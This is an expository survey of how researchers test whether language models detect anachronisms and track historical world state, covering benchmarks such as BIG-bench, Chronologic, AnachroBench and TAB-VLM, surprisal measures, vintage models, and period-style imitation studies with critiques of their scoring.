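# Anachronism detection as a test of whether language models track the state of the world

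## What is an anachronism, and why test a language model with one?

An anachronism is an object, fact, word or attitude placed in a time to which it does not belong. In one example, Abraham Lincoln turns on a microphone before he speaks at Gettysburg. PBS, the American public broadcaster, dates the Gettysburg Address to 19 November 1863, and practical microphones came only in the later 1870s. The example comes from BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tasks for comparing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In its anachronisms task, the model reads single sentences and answers yes or no to whether each one mixes things that could not have existed together. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models judge their own performance, gives another item from the task, in which a man talks into his iPhone during the bombardment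 of Iwo Jima.

Scholars have long used anachronisms to detect forgeries. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery, partly because the decree supposedly dates from 315 or 317 but refers to Constantinople, a name the city received in 330. In the early nineteenth century, Jeremy Bentham listed two signs of a forged document: it mentions facts later than its date, or it uses words that came into use later. Research on language models needs a similar distinction between period style (the vocabulary, syntax and tone typical of writing from a given time) and period content (the facts, beliefs and attitudes that a writer of that time could have held).

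People already rely on language models to place information in the right period. Some social scientists hope to use them as stand-ins for writers of the past. Economists test forecasting models on past events, most conveniently by telling the model to use only information from before some date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, point out that a model can follow such an instruction only if it can work out what "before 2016" covers. This ability is also relevant to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, including the date.

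### Four kinds of anachronism

The simplest anachronisms to check are impossible objects and meetings, such as Lincoln's microphone or a dinner between Napoleon, who died in 1821, and Einstein, who was born in 1879. Comparing two dates is enough to identify them. A rule of thumb is not quite enough, though. A photograph of President James Polk may sound as wrong as Lincoln's microphone, but Polk did pose for one in 1849.

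Knowledge not yet available is harder to catch, because every object in the text may belong to the period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 866 items from 187 English-language texts, covering the years 1831 to 1930. One item asks for a paragraph that a US Army engineer might have written in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. The real engineer, J. G. Barnard, expected rifled guns to play an important part in future. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote that they would eventually supersede the smooth-bores, and the benchmark's editors rejected the paragraph as too confident about how things would turn out. Although both kinds of gun existed in 1861, there were not yet grounds for that certainty.

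A true statement can therefore be an anachronism. Beri-beri comes from a nutritional deficiency, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) note in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that writers of the early twentieth century often explained it as a fungal disease. If a model gives the modern explanation while imitating an encyclopedia of 1910, the explanation is correct but probably not one that such an encyclopedia would have given.

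A word or phrase can also be anachronistic, and a phrase can be so even when all its words are old enough. An 1888 medical textbook in the *Chronologic* collection calls the stroke of the ventricle the "real cause" of blood flow. A present-day model, answering the same question, called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960. Underwood and colleagues add that the difference is not only stylistic, since "real cause" implies that there is a single cause and "primary driver" does not. Because style and content overlap here, it will be hard to measure one without the other. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related error involving Roget's *Thesaurus* of 1911. Under the heading for right-handedness, Roget lists words such as "dexter" and "starboard", while the model produced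 "adroitness" and "deftness", which belong under skill.

Anachronistic attitudes are the hardest kind of anachronism to define. Descriptions of non-European places written around 1910 tend to slide into racial generalisation, so a model that describes such places with present-day tact has departed from the period even if it gets every fact right. In the 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues asked three expert readers whether passages by models were plausible for a writer in 1914. The readers agreed 79.4 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They found the work difficult because some judgments needed extra research into the facts of 1914, and others required them to decide how ethnocentric a passage had to be to be plausible.

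### What a model learns from text

A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that did come next. Over billions of tokens, the model learns a great deal about which words tend to appear together. Long sentences, "hitherto" and "ordnance" tend to appear together, and a model can learn to produce them together without connecting any of them to a year.

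To reject a claim that Lincoln used a microphone at Gettysburg, a model has to associate microphones with one date and Gettysburg with another, then compare the two. Ordinary training text gives little direct help with this because most of it has no date attached. For example, older books place Alsace in Germany and newer ones place it in France, and the model trains on both without labels showing which is which. It may well learn from the surrounding words which period each claim belongs to, but nothing in the training procedure requires it to keep track of dates.

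*AnachroBench* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, shows that a model can recognise a scene's period and still fail to judge whether the scene is historically consistent. On 84 hard pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right period from a list of options 69.0 percent of the time, but scored only 10.7 percent on paired questions about historical consistency. When the testers added a note that named the relevant object and gave the period of its invention or spread, the consistency score rose to 92.9 percent. This suggests that GPT-4o had lacked the date, but the note also showed which object mattered, so the model may instead have overlooked that object. Llama-3.2-11B, a smaller model from Meta, scored 4.8 percent with or without the note.

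A language model can correctly date each event in a list and still fail to put the events in order. To rule out ignorance of the dates, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the year of each of a long list of twentieth-century events, removed those it misdated, and then had it sort the rest chronologically. It always ordered two events correctly. With five events, it produced a perfect order in 45 percent of trials, and with twenty it never did, although the order was usually close.

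### Surprisal, cutoffs and types of model

Since a model assigns a probability to each token, one can measure how improbable it finds a whole text. The surprisal of a token is its negative log probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | everything before it)

A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprisal, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and dividing that sum by the text's length in bytes (roughly, characters) makes texts of different lengths comparable.

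Surprisal should rise when a text comes from after a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this for several models. TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, averages 1.235 bits of surprisal per byte on text from before its cutoff and 1.604 on text from after it, an increase of 30 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a cutoff of 2023, rises from 0.855 to 1.214, an increase of 42 percent. But later text differs from earlier text in its idioms as well as its events, and a single average does not separate the two effects.

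Surprisal, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, does not work as an anachronism detector by itself. A device is a fairly natural continuation of "Lincoln turned on the" whatever the year, while an authentic but obscure term from 1863 may get a very low probability. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues measured which of several answers was most probable under each model, where one answer was genuine and the others were wrong or out of period. On fill-in-the-gap questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with mostly modern training data, ranked the genuine answer first 8.6 percent of the time, worse than random guessing. The answers were long enough for style to determine the ranking, and Qwen rated modern-sounding wrong answers as more probable than genuine old ones. Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, ranked the genuine answer first 39.5 percent of the time.

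Talkie and TypewriterLM are vintage models, meaning that their developers trained them only on text from before a chosen date. This does not make them write from the standpoint of any particular earlier year. If a user asks Talkie to write as an engineer of 1861, it can still draw on almost seventy years of later text, including plenty about which guns prevailed.

The way a model's training ended also affects what one can ask it. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, so it continues text, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models with only pre-1918 Polish in their training data, had to plan its evaluation around this limit. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable replies, so it answers. This extra training can change results considerably.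 When models wrote passages freely in *Chronologic*, the base version of Talkie scored 12.6 out of 100 and the instruction-tuned version scored 32.9. A base model's failure on a test it could not follow is therefore little evidence about its grasp of dates.

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and this seems to matter a lot for chronology. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman found that GPT-5, at medium or high reasoning effort, made no errors at any list length on the sorting tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed. At low effort, it got worse as the lists grew, like the older models. One plausible explanation is that writing out steps lets a model list the dates and compare them, instead of having to work out the whole order as it answers.

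### What it would mean to track the world

The world state at a given date is what is true, what exists and what is known at that date. The as-of date is the date a model must treat as the present when it answers. A model tracks the world state, in a testable sense, if its answers change when the world changed between two as-of dates, and if its other answers reflect the consequences of that change.

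In the Alsace example, the region is part of Germany in 1910 and part of France in 1925. A model might get both right from two memorised sentences, so the test depends mostly on follow-up questions, such as which army would call up a young man from Strasbourg and whether he earns marks or francs. If the model places Strasbourg in Germany in 1910 but says he earns francs, it has retrieved a fact without tracking the world that goes with it. Some answers should also stay the same. The Rhine runs past the city in both years, and a model that changed every answer whenever it saw a new date would be no better.

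Questions about things that did not exist yet call for a different response. One *Chronologic* item asks, from the standpoint of a radio hobbyist's textbook from 1924, for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. Such antennas date from the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information", and a model that knows their real advantages must withhold them to pass. A model could also pass by giving this reply whenever an old date and a technical term occur together, so it makes sense to ask the same question as of 1955, when it has an answer. A test can also check the consequences by asking the model to design a portable radio as of 1924, which should have some other kind of antenna.

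Some evidence suggests that models respond to the standpoint they are given. Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their questions with the context descriptions shuffled, so that a question came with the wrong date, author or type of book. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on written passages. The model was clearly using the descriptions, but they contained much more than dates, and a model that used them only to adjust its tone would lose points too. A test that varies style and content independently could show whether a model adjusts more than its tone.

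This definition concerns behaviour only. It leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles a timeline.

### Recognising an error and avoiding one

The Lincoln question is much easier than ordinary use because it alerts the model to a possible anachronism. Someone has picked out a single sentence and asked whether the times in it agree, so the model only has to look up the dates and compare them. When a model writes a paragraph as an engineer of 1861, nobody asks it to check the dates. It chooses each token based on the ones before it, and it may write a phrase like "will eventually supersede" because that is the most likely continuation, given all the later books in which rifled guns did win. An anachronism can therefore appear without the model having treated it as a claim about 1861.

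A model might therefore recognise an error that it still makes. Underwood's group found something similar with reasoning models, which could usually tell their own weak imitations from genuine period text when shown the two side by side. Conversely, a vintage model with a cutoff of 1860 would never mention an iPhone, but it might be unable to explain what is wrong with the man at Iwo Jima.

In a test, a model can count as noticing an anachronism if it flags the misplaced content when given the chance, or if it corrects or omits the content as it writes. Neither criterion requires a claim about what goes on inside the model. The 1861 paragraph is an example of the hard case, because its vocabulary and guns fit the period and only its confidence comes from a later time. The question is whether a model writing in one era's style can notice that its content belongs to another.

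## Can models spot an impossible date when asked directly?

Early language models did poorly at detecting anachronisms even when asked directly, which is the easiest test. The BIG-bench anachronisms task, which includes the sentence about Lincoln's microphone, asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing scores about 50 percent. *Word Sense Disambiguation on BIG-bench (Anachronisms)*, a community leaderboard on Papers With Code 2, lists scores for two DeepMind models, Gopher (announced in 2021) and Chinchilla (2022). After seeing five solved examples, Gopher scored 56.4 percent and Chinchilla 69.1 percent. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but DeepMind trained it on several times as much text, so the extra text probably helped more than size did.

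Recent scores are harder to interpret. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 150 of the items to twelve models in 2026, and the average was 69 percent, almost exactly Chinchilla's score. The best models may still have improved in those four years, but the average is a poor measure of this because the twelve ranged from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet down to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The prompt also made each model rate its effort, its self-esteem and five other things in a strict format, which may have caused the weaker models to miss some correct answers. The average is more useful for comparing difficulty. The same models averaged 89 percent on BIG-bench questions about cause and effect and 86 percent on questions about physical intuition, so anachronisms were harder for them than either.

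A wrong answer on this task also doesn't reveal whether the model lacked a date or failed to compare two dates it knew.

### The interval rule

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman designed their tests to separate ignorance from bad reasoning. They checked that the model could date each event and give the start years of presidencies. But they describe no similar check for the dates of inventions, births and deaths, which their anachronism tests also depend on.

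The first of those tests asks whether a US president could have done something while in office, such as make a telephone call or fly in an airplane. It pairs 43 presidents with 12 to 15 activities. (Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump are missing because their terms were not consecutive.) Suppose a president's term runs from year a to year b, and a technology exists from year t onwards. The statement is possible if the two periods share at least one year:

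[a, b] ∩ [t, ∞) ≠ ∅

Since the technology never goes away, this reduces to b ≥ t, meaning the president must not have left office before it arrived. For something that ended, such as a state that dissolved, one would also have to check that the term began before that end.

Few technologies arrive on a single date, so some of the activities have a grey zone, which runs from the invention to its first recorded use in the White House. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman dropped every president whose term overlapped the grey zone for that activity. They date the telephone to 1877 in general use and to 1879 in the White House. A telephone call was therefore impossible for Andrew Johnson, who served from 1865 to 1869, and possible for Chester Arthur, who served from 1881 to 1885. The terms of Ulysses Grant (1869 to 1877) and Rutherford Hayes (1877 to 1881) overlap the grey zone, so neither should appear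 in the test with a telephone.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the only model given these tests, judged 6, 10 or 20 statements at a time and could answer only "Possible" or "Not possible". In the published table, its accuracy ranges from 90.8 to 99.8 percent, but the lower end looks like a copying error because the rows for batches of ten exactly match the results of a different test. The other rows range from 98.2 to 99.8 percent.

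The score is very good, but the test is fairly easy. Most pairs of presidents and inventions are decades apart (one of the examples in the prompt has George Washington joining a Zoom call), and the grey zones remove many of the closest cases. A rough sense of which presidents came early and which inventions came late would be enough to answer most of the remaining questions.

### What GPT-4.1 got wrong

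The errors are more informative than the score. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman list seven, and two of these look like mistakes in the answer key. They mark GPT-4.1 wrong for denying that Grant could have used the White House telephone, but by their own account the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after he left office. Under the grey-zone rule, the pair should not have been in the test. They also mark the model wrong for accepting that John Quincy Adams, president from 1825 to 1829, could have appeared in a photograph while in office. They date photography from 1839, when it became practical, but their timeline for another test puts its invention in 1826, during his term. Adams did sit for a photograph in 1843, after leaving office, and that may be why the model said yes.

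GPT-4.1 also accepted that Barack Obama and George W. Bush could have used generative AI while president. The answer for Obama depends a little on how generative AI is defined, since researchers had neural networks that generated images by 2014. Bush left office in January 2009, and it is hard to find a definition that would make the answer correct for him.

The oddest errors concern Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. GPT-4.1 answered that neither could have appeared in a photograph while president, even though a solved example in the prompt listed a photograph of James K. Polk as possible. Because the inventions in this test have no end date, anything possible for Polk was also possible for every later president. The correct answer therefore required only knowing that Taylor succeeded Polk and Fillmore succeeded Taylor, which GPT-4.1 had almost certainly learned. A model that tracks the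 world state should infer this kind of consequence from a change, but GPT-4.1 did not do so here, at least when it had to answer without writing out any steps.

### Were they all alive at the same time?

Asking whether something was possible can also be ambiguous. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked whether Hayes could have exchanged letters with Dwight Eisenhower, GPT-4.1 first answered that the two could not have met, but its response then noted that both were alive between 1890 and 1893. It concluded that a meeting was chronologically possible but implausible, which is reasonable because Eisenhower was two years old when Hayes died. The researchers therefore replaced the question with a purely chronological one, asking whether two, three or four given presidents were all alive at the same time.

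The answer is yes if the latest birth in the group comes no later than the earliest death:

max(births) ≤ min(deaths)

Lincoln (1809 to 1865), Grant (1822 to 1885), Woodrow Wilson (1856 to 1924) and Theodore Roosevelt (1858 to 1919) were all alive between the latest birth, Roosevelt's in 1858, and the earliest death, Lincoln's in 1865. If Calvin Coolidge, born in 1872, replaces Roosevelt, the four were never all alive at once, because Coolidge was born after Lincoln died.

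This rule uses whole years, which are a little too coarse. Warren Harding was born in November 1865, after Lincoln died in April of that year, but the rule counts them as having been alive at the same time. A model that correctly answered no would be marked wrong. Such cases are probably too rare to affect the totals much.

GPT-4.1's results depended heavily on whether the right answer was yes or no. The ranges below cover batches of six and of ten questions, and all the questions in a batch had the same correct answer.

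| Presidents in the group | Overlapping groups that GPT-4.1 accepted | Non-overlapping groups that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6–90.8% | 94.4–95.0% |
| 3 | 76.6–79.7% | 91.2–92.9% |
| 4 | 62.4–65.6% | 93.0–95.5% |

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman report that GPT-4.1's recall, the share of real positives it catches, fell to between 62 and 66 percent. The numbers make sense only if "yes" is the positive answer. GPT-4.1 therefore recognised 62 to 66 percent of the groups of four that really had been alive together and wrongly flagged the rest as impossible. It rarely accepted an impossible group. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman define the positive answer as "Not possible", which would mean that GPT-4.1 missed more than a third of the anachronisms. But they give no recall for the batches in which every correct answer is no, on the grounds that these contain no positives. Under their stated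 definition, every correct answer in those batches would be positive.

Some of these false alarms probably had little to do with dates. GPT-4.1 accepted 74 to 80 percent of the overlapping groups of four when half the groups in a batch overlapped, clearly more than when all of them did. The other questions in a batch have no bearing on when four presidents lived, but a response bias against answering yes ten times in a row would produce this difference.

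Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman say the decline from two presidents to four reflects a basic difficulty in reasoning about several lifetimes at once. That may be right, but groups of four that overlap also usually do so by fewer years than pairs, because each added lifetime can only shorten the period that everyone shares. Shorter overlaps make larger groups harder to judge. Comparing pairs and groups of four with equally long overlaps would separate the two explanations.

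### Why ordering looks so much harder

GPT-4.1 detected anachronisms with 98 percent accuracy, but it could not reliably put events in order. Only 10 percent of its orderings of ten events were perfect, and none of its orderings of twenty events were.

Much of this contrast comes from the scoring. Alongside perfect orderings, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman report Kendall's τ, which compares the number of pairs in the right order (C) with the number in the wrong order (D) among n items:

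τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A τ of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. GPT-4.1's τ was 0.88 with five events, 0.88 with ten and 0.87 with twenty, so it reversed about 6 percent of pairs at each length. A list of five events contains only 10 pairs, which leaves a fair chance of getting them all right. A list of twenty contains 190, and the model reversed about 12 of them. The perfect orderings disappeared mostly because longer lists gave the model more chances to make a mistake. Its accuracy on individual pairs fell noticeably only with much longer lists, where it reversed about 10 percent of pairs at fifty events and 17 percent at a hundred.

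Each anachronism question tests one comparison and is scored separately. A model that gets one comparison in sixteen wrong will look competent on these questions but will usually fail to produce a perfect list of twenty.

GPT-4.1 showed a different weakness when sorting presidents. It put ten randomly chosen presidents in perfect order 36 percent of the time, and never did so with thirty or more. When it received all 43 names, a list that left out only Cleveland and Trump, it got the relative order almost entirely right but added names that were not on the list in 95 percent of trials. It seems to have recited a memorised list instead of sorting the one in the prompt. With medium-length lists, it tended to omit Polk and Andrew Jackson and add Obama, Joe Biden and the Bushes.

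Writing out intermediate steps removed nearly all of these errors. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than GPT-4.1 on presidents when it answered immediately, but it made no mistakes at any list length when it could reason first. GPT-5 at medium effort also made none. In the visible reasoning from one trial, Claude lists the terms of office, marks the names that are not in the prompt, and then gives the order. These perfect scores are for presidents, whose sequence a model can recite and then prune, while a list of unrelated events has no such sequence.

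A harder version of the task asked models to pick out the 15 presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and put them in order. GPT-4.1 never chose the right set in 100 attempts, and it always included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born in neither state. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right set twice without reasoning and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort did so all 100 times. Instructions to ignore everything after a given date require the same kind of filtering, so the result is relevant to look-ahead bias, in which later outcomes leak into a forecast of past events.

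No reasoning model took the test with four presidents' lifetimes. A reasoning model would probably do much better than GPT-4.1, because after writing down the four birth dates and four death dates, it only has to compare two numbers.

### What general benchmarks of temporal reasoning test

TimeBench, TRAM and ChronoSense, three widely used benchmarks of temporal reasoning, mostly don't test whether models can spot impossible dates. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman describe them as isolating particular kinds of inference, often in new or hypothetical scenarios, and concentrating on pairs of events or short sequences. For example, a model might be given the start and end dates of two invented wars and have to say whether one took place during the other. ChronoSense uses the computer scientist James Allen's thirteen possible relations between two intervals, such as one overlapping, containing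 or finishing with the other. Only "before" and "after" leave a gap between the intervals, which would make a meeting an anachronism. The other eleven allow a meeting, if a shared boundary year counts as an overlap. Invented scenarios have the advantage that a model can't answer from memory. But because the prompt supplies the dates, a good score doesn't show that the model would retrieve the right dates itself or think to compare them.

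### Anachronisms in pictures

A sentence about Lincoln and a microphone names both things the model has to compare. Two benchmarks from 2026 use pictures instead, so the model has to identify what to compare. *AnachroBench* took 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929 and used an image model to insert a modern object, such as a drone or a golf cart, into a copy of each. The benchmark then asked two separate questions: whether the object was in the image and, without mentioning the object, whether the scene was consistent with a given country and period.

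Models often reported seeing the object but still accepted the scene. Among altered photographs where the model had correctly reported the object, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 92.2 percent and GPT-4o rejected 73.8 percent. Most of the 14 openly available models rejected fewer than half. Three human evaluators averaged 88.9 percent on a sample of the photographs. When the testers inserted objects that did belong to the period, GPT-4o and three other commercial models accepted the scene between 84.3 and 99.6 percent of the time, so these four were not simply rejecting any photograph that looked edited.

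The rejection rate depended heavily on the type of object. Averaged over all the models, they rejected the scene 59.9 percent of the time when they had seen a helicopter in it, but only 20.1 percent of the time when they had seen a traffic cone. Traffic cones are so ordinary that few people could say when they first appeared, and a model may have read very little that connects them with a date.

To see whether models used the inserted object at all, the testers asked six models to give evidence for each verdict on the altered photographs. They used the 84 hard pairs, on which GPT-4o had improved so much when given a note about the object's date. The models mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct answers but in only 28 of 329 wrong ones. GPT-4o did not mention it in any of its 60 wrong answers. This makes it more likely that GPT-4o had overlooked the object when judging the scene as a whole,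 though a model that has not learned when traffic cones were introduced would also have no reason to mention one.

The other benchmark requires the model to date the objects as well. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents TAB-VLM, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about Indian artifacts, with 100 questions of each of six types. The researchers started with about 220,000 objects in online museum collections and kept 1,600 after removing duplicates and anything with a disputed date. The artifacts cover eight periods, from before 3300 BCE to the present. The model sees only photographs, with no captions.

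| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which materials did not yet exist | 92.1% | 85.3% | 6.25% |
| Name the artifact's period | 65.0% | 60.3% | 25% |
| Find the one artifact of four from another period | 57.1% | 45.3% | 25% |
| Say which techniques were available | 56.0% | 49.8% | 6.25% |
| Find the three artifacts of five from one period | 45.2% | 32.3% | 10% |
| Put four artifacts in order | 37.2% | 30.7% | 4.2% |
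| Overall | 58.7% | 50.4% | 12.8% |

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, performed best of the ten models. The weakest, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, scored 19.7 percent overall and did worse than chance at ordering. Ranjan and colleagues give no human score, so it's unclear how well a museum curator would do from photographs alone.

Models did best by far on the question about materials, which comes closest to anachronism detection. But its wrong answers include plastic and acrylic, which a model could reject for almost any ancient object without dating the one in the picture. The scores on the other tasks suggest that models often could not date the objects pictured. Ranjan and colleagues found that models tended to judge age by wear. GPT-5.2, for example, placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a weathered sculpture that was many centuries younger. When looking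 for artifacts from the same period, models often grouped all the terracotta together regardless of date.

Ranjan and colleagues examined 96 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, 16 from each task, to find out why models failed. They attributed 63 percent to failures to compare artifacts across time, 29 percent to missing knowledge and 8 percent to misreading the image. They conclude that difficulty with comparison limits these models more than lack of knowledge does.

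I̶t̶ is a natural conclusion, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest.

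## Does writing in a period's style keep a model to what the period knew?

A language model can write in the style of 1910 and still include things nobody knew then. Researchers can check the style fairly easily, because software can estimate a text's date from its wording, but checking the content is much harder.

### How software dates a text

Most dating programs sort passages into fixed periods, such as centuries. The traditional method starts with passages of known date and turns each into a list of word weights. A word gets more weight if it occurs often in the passage and less if it occurs in many other passages, so "the" gets almost none and "hath" gets a lot. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, then looks for the boundary that best separates one period's passages from another's. The method uses only changes in how common words and spellings were over time, so it needs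 no facts about history.

*Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026) compared this method with seven language models, most of them from 2024. The models dated short extracts from Portuguese texts, from British books and from a collection based on the archive of the *Spectator* magazine. The periods were broad, a century each for the Portuguese texts and 70 years each for the British books. The table shows results for the British books after each language model had seen five solved examples. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a period's passages that the program finds with how often it is right when it names that period. A perfect score is 1.

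| Length of extract | Support vector machine | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 50 tokens | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

With ten tokens, the older method easily performed best. With a hundred, the two commercial models outperformed it, while Llama did about as well as random guessing among three periods. Further training on dated passages raised the scores of Llama and three other small models to between 0.61 and 0.78 across the three collections.

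However, a correct date doesn't prove that a model worked it out from the style. One sample prompt for the British books contains the opening of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that recognises the novel can recall its publication date without analysing the style. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that the models may have seen the test texts in training.

Raihan and Zampieri also tried the reverse task by having GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini imitate the texts in each collection. The four smaller models, after their further training, then dated the imitations. In six of twelve comparisons, they dated the imitations more accurately than they had dated genuine text, and in the other six less accurately. Raihan and Zampieri treat similar scores on imitations and genuine text as a sign of good imitation. But an imitation that overuses a period's most typical words could be easier to date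 than genuine text, so a high score may also indicate exaggeration.

### Imitating the books of 1905 to 1914

Underwood and colleagues (2025) used a dating model to measure how well language models imitate a single decade. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classification, to predict the publication year of American texts from 1810 to 2009. They then gave GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, along with each book's date, and asked it to continue each passage in the same style for at least 200 words.

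One passage from 1913 discusses film projection and ends with the use of "cold light" in photography. In its continuation, GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized" the field and mentioned its value for "wildlife and candid human photography". Photographers took such pictures in 1913, but the term "candid" was not applied to photography until around 1930.

For comparison, the researchers used GPT-1914, a vintage model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It has 774 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Training it took 90 hours on eight graphics processors and cost an estimated $1,440. Its training data did not include the books that supplied the test passages. Later vintage models are much larger, and *A Language Model from 1913* lists one with 7 billion parameters and another with 13 billion.

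The dating model's guess about any one passage is unreliable, and its guesses spread over many decades even for genuine books. Underwood and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of guesses, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(t) be the share of genuine passages that the dating model assigns to period t, and Q(t) the share of imitations. The average of the two is M(t) = (P(t) + Q(t))/2, and the divergence measures how far P and Q lie from that average:

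JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂(P(t)/M(t)) + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂(Q(t)/M(t))

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose there are only two periods, before and after 1950, and the dating model puts 80 percent of genuine passages before 1950 and 20 percent after. If it splits the imitations 75 to 25, the divergence is about 0.003. If it splits them 20 to 80, the divergence is about 0.28. The study reports these values for the real continuations:

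| Source of the continuations | Divergence from genuine prose |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown one passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, shown twenty passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period prose | 0.002 |

(The study doesn't give the base of its logarithms. With natural logarithms the maximum would be 0.69, which would make GPT-4o's results look even worse.)

GPT-4o's imitations mostly sounded like the twenty-first century, and showing it twenty passages instead of one did not help. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, helped a great deal. After training on about two thousand pairs of passages and continuations from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched the genuine distribution almost exactly.

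The divergence measure captures little about content, as GPT-1914's low score shows. Given the same passage on cold light, GPT-1914 wrote about collodion paper and gelatine plates in a convincing period voice, but it also advised that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least", which makes no sense in any period. The measure doesn't detect this kind of nonsense, so it will also miss a fact from 1950 if the sentence around it sounds right.

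### What expert readers noticed

To test content, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages from the same decade on topics that people now understand differently. The passages included encyclopedia entries on beri-beri, then often blamed on a fungus, and on Alsace, then part of Germany. For each passage, the researchers wrote a short question that a reader could answer from it.

Another passage, from the French astronomer Théophile Moreux's 1913 book *A Day in the Moon*, imagines a richly coloured sunrise on the Moon. In fact, the Moon's sky stays black because there is almost no air to scatter sunlight. Astronomers in 1913 knew about the missing air, so Moreux could in principle have worked this out. But nobody had yet seen a photograph taken on an airless world, and Underwood and colleagues think this is why he pictured the scene as he did. A present-day model's training data includes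 many descriptions of the Apollo photographs. If the model describes a black sky in elegant Edwardian prose, it states nothing that was unknown in 1913, but its description still draws on photographs from 1969.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and passages for $29.50 in total. They made five versions, each trained on four-fifths of the material and tested on the remaining fifth, so no version had seen the genuine answers to its test questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning answered the same questions.

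Three experts each judged whether 120 answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. Later, a new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, one genuine and three from models, and tried to pick the genuine one.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible | Picked as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
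| Genuine passage | not rated | 56% |

The 80 percent is hard to interpret, partly because the first group never rated the genuine passages. If they had found only 85 percent of those plausible, the fine-tuned model would have come close to matching the genuine text.

The readers' 79.4 percent agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. They called answers plausible about twice as often as implausible, and at those rates two people judging at random would agree about 56 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

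κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study reports a kappa of 0.554, so the readers got a little over halfway from chance to full agreement.

Beri-beri shows why the task was so hard. The biochemist Casimir Funk had argued in 1912 that the disease came from a missing "vitamine", so a well-informed writer in 1914 could have given something like the modern explanation, though most reference books would not have. To judge such an answer, a reader has to know what people believed in 1914, how quickly new ideas spread, and what kind of writer the model is imitating.

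The readers also did not penalize disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to 20 percent of answers, depending on the model. These disclaimers suggest that the model took the date into account, but they are themselves anachronisms, since a writer in 1914 could not list discoveries that had not yet been made.

The four-way comparison avoids many of these problems because the reader only has to decide which passage seems most authentic. The experts picked the genuine passage in 83 of 149 choices and the fine-tuned model's answer in 45. If the two had been indistinguishable, each would have been picked about 64 times. So the fine-tuned model fooled the experts quite often, but they could still tell the difference.

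The study only partly supports the conclusion that the model had the right style and the wrong content. The divergence of 0.002 was for a different model, fine-tuned on two thousand continuations instead of about two hundred answers. The study also reports which passages the readers picked but not why. They may have noticed later knowledge, or flaws of style that the dating model was too crude to detect.

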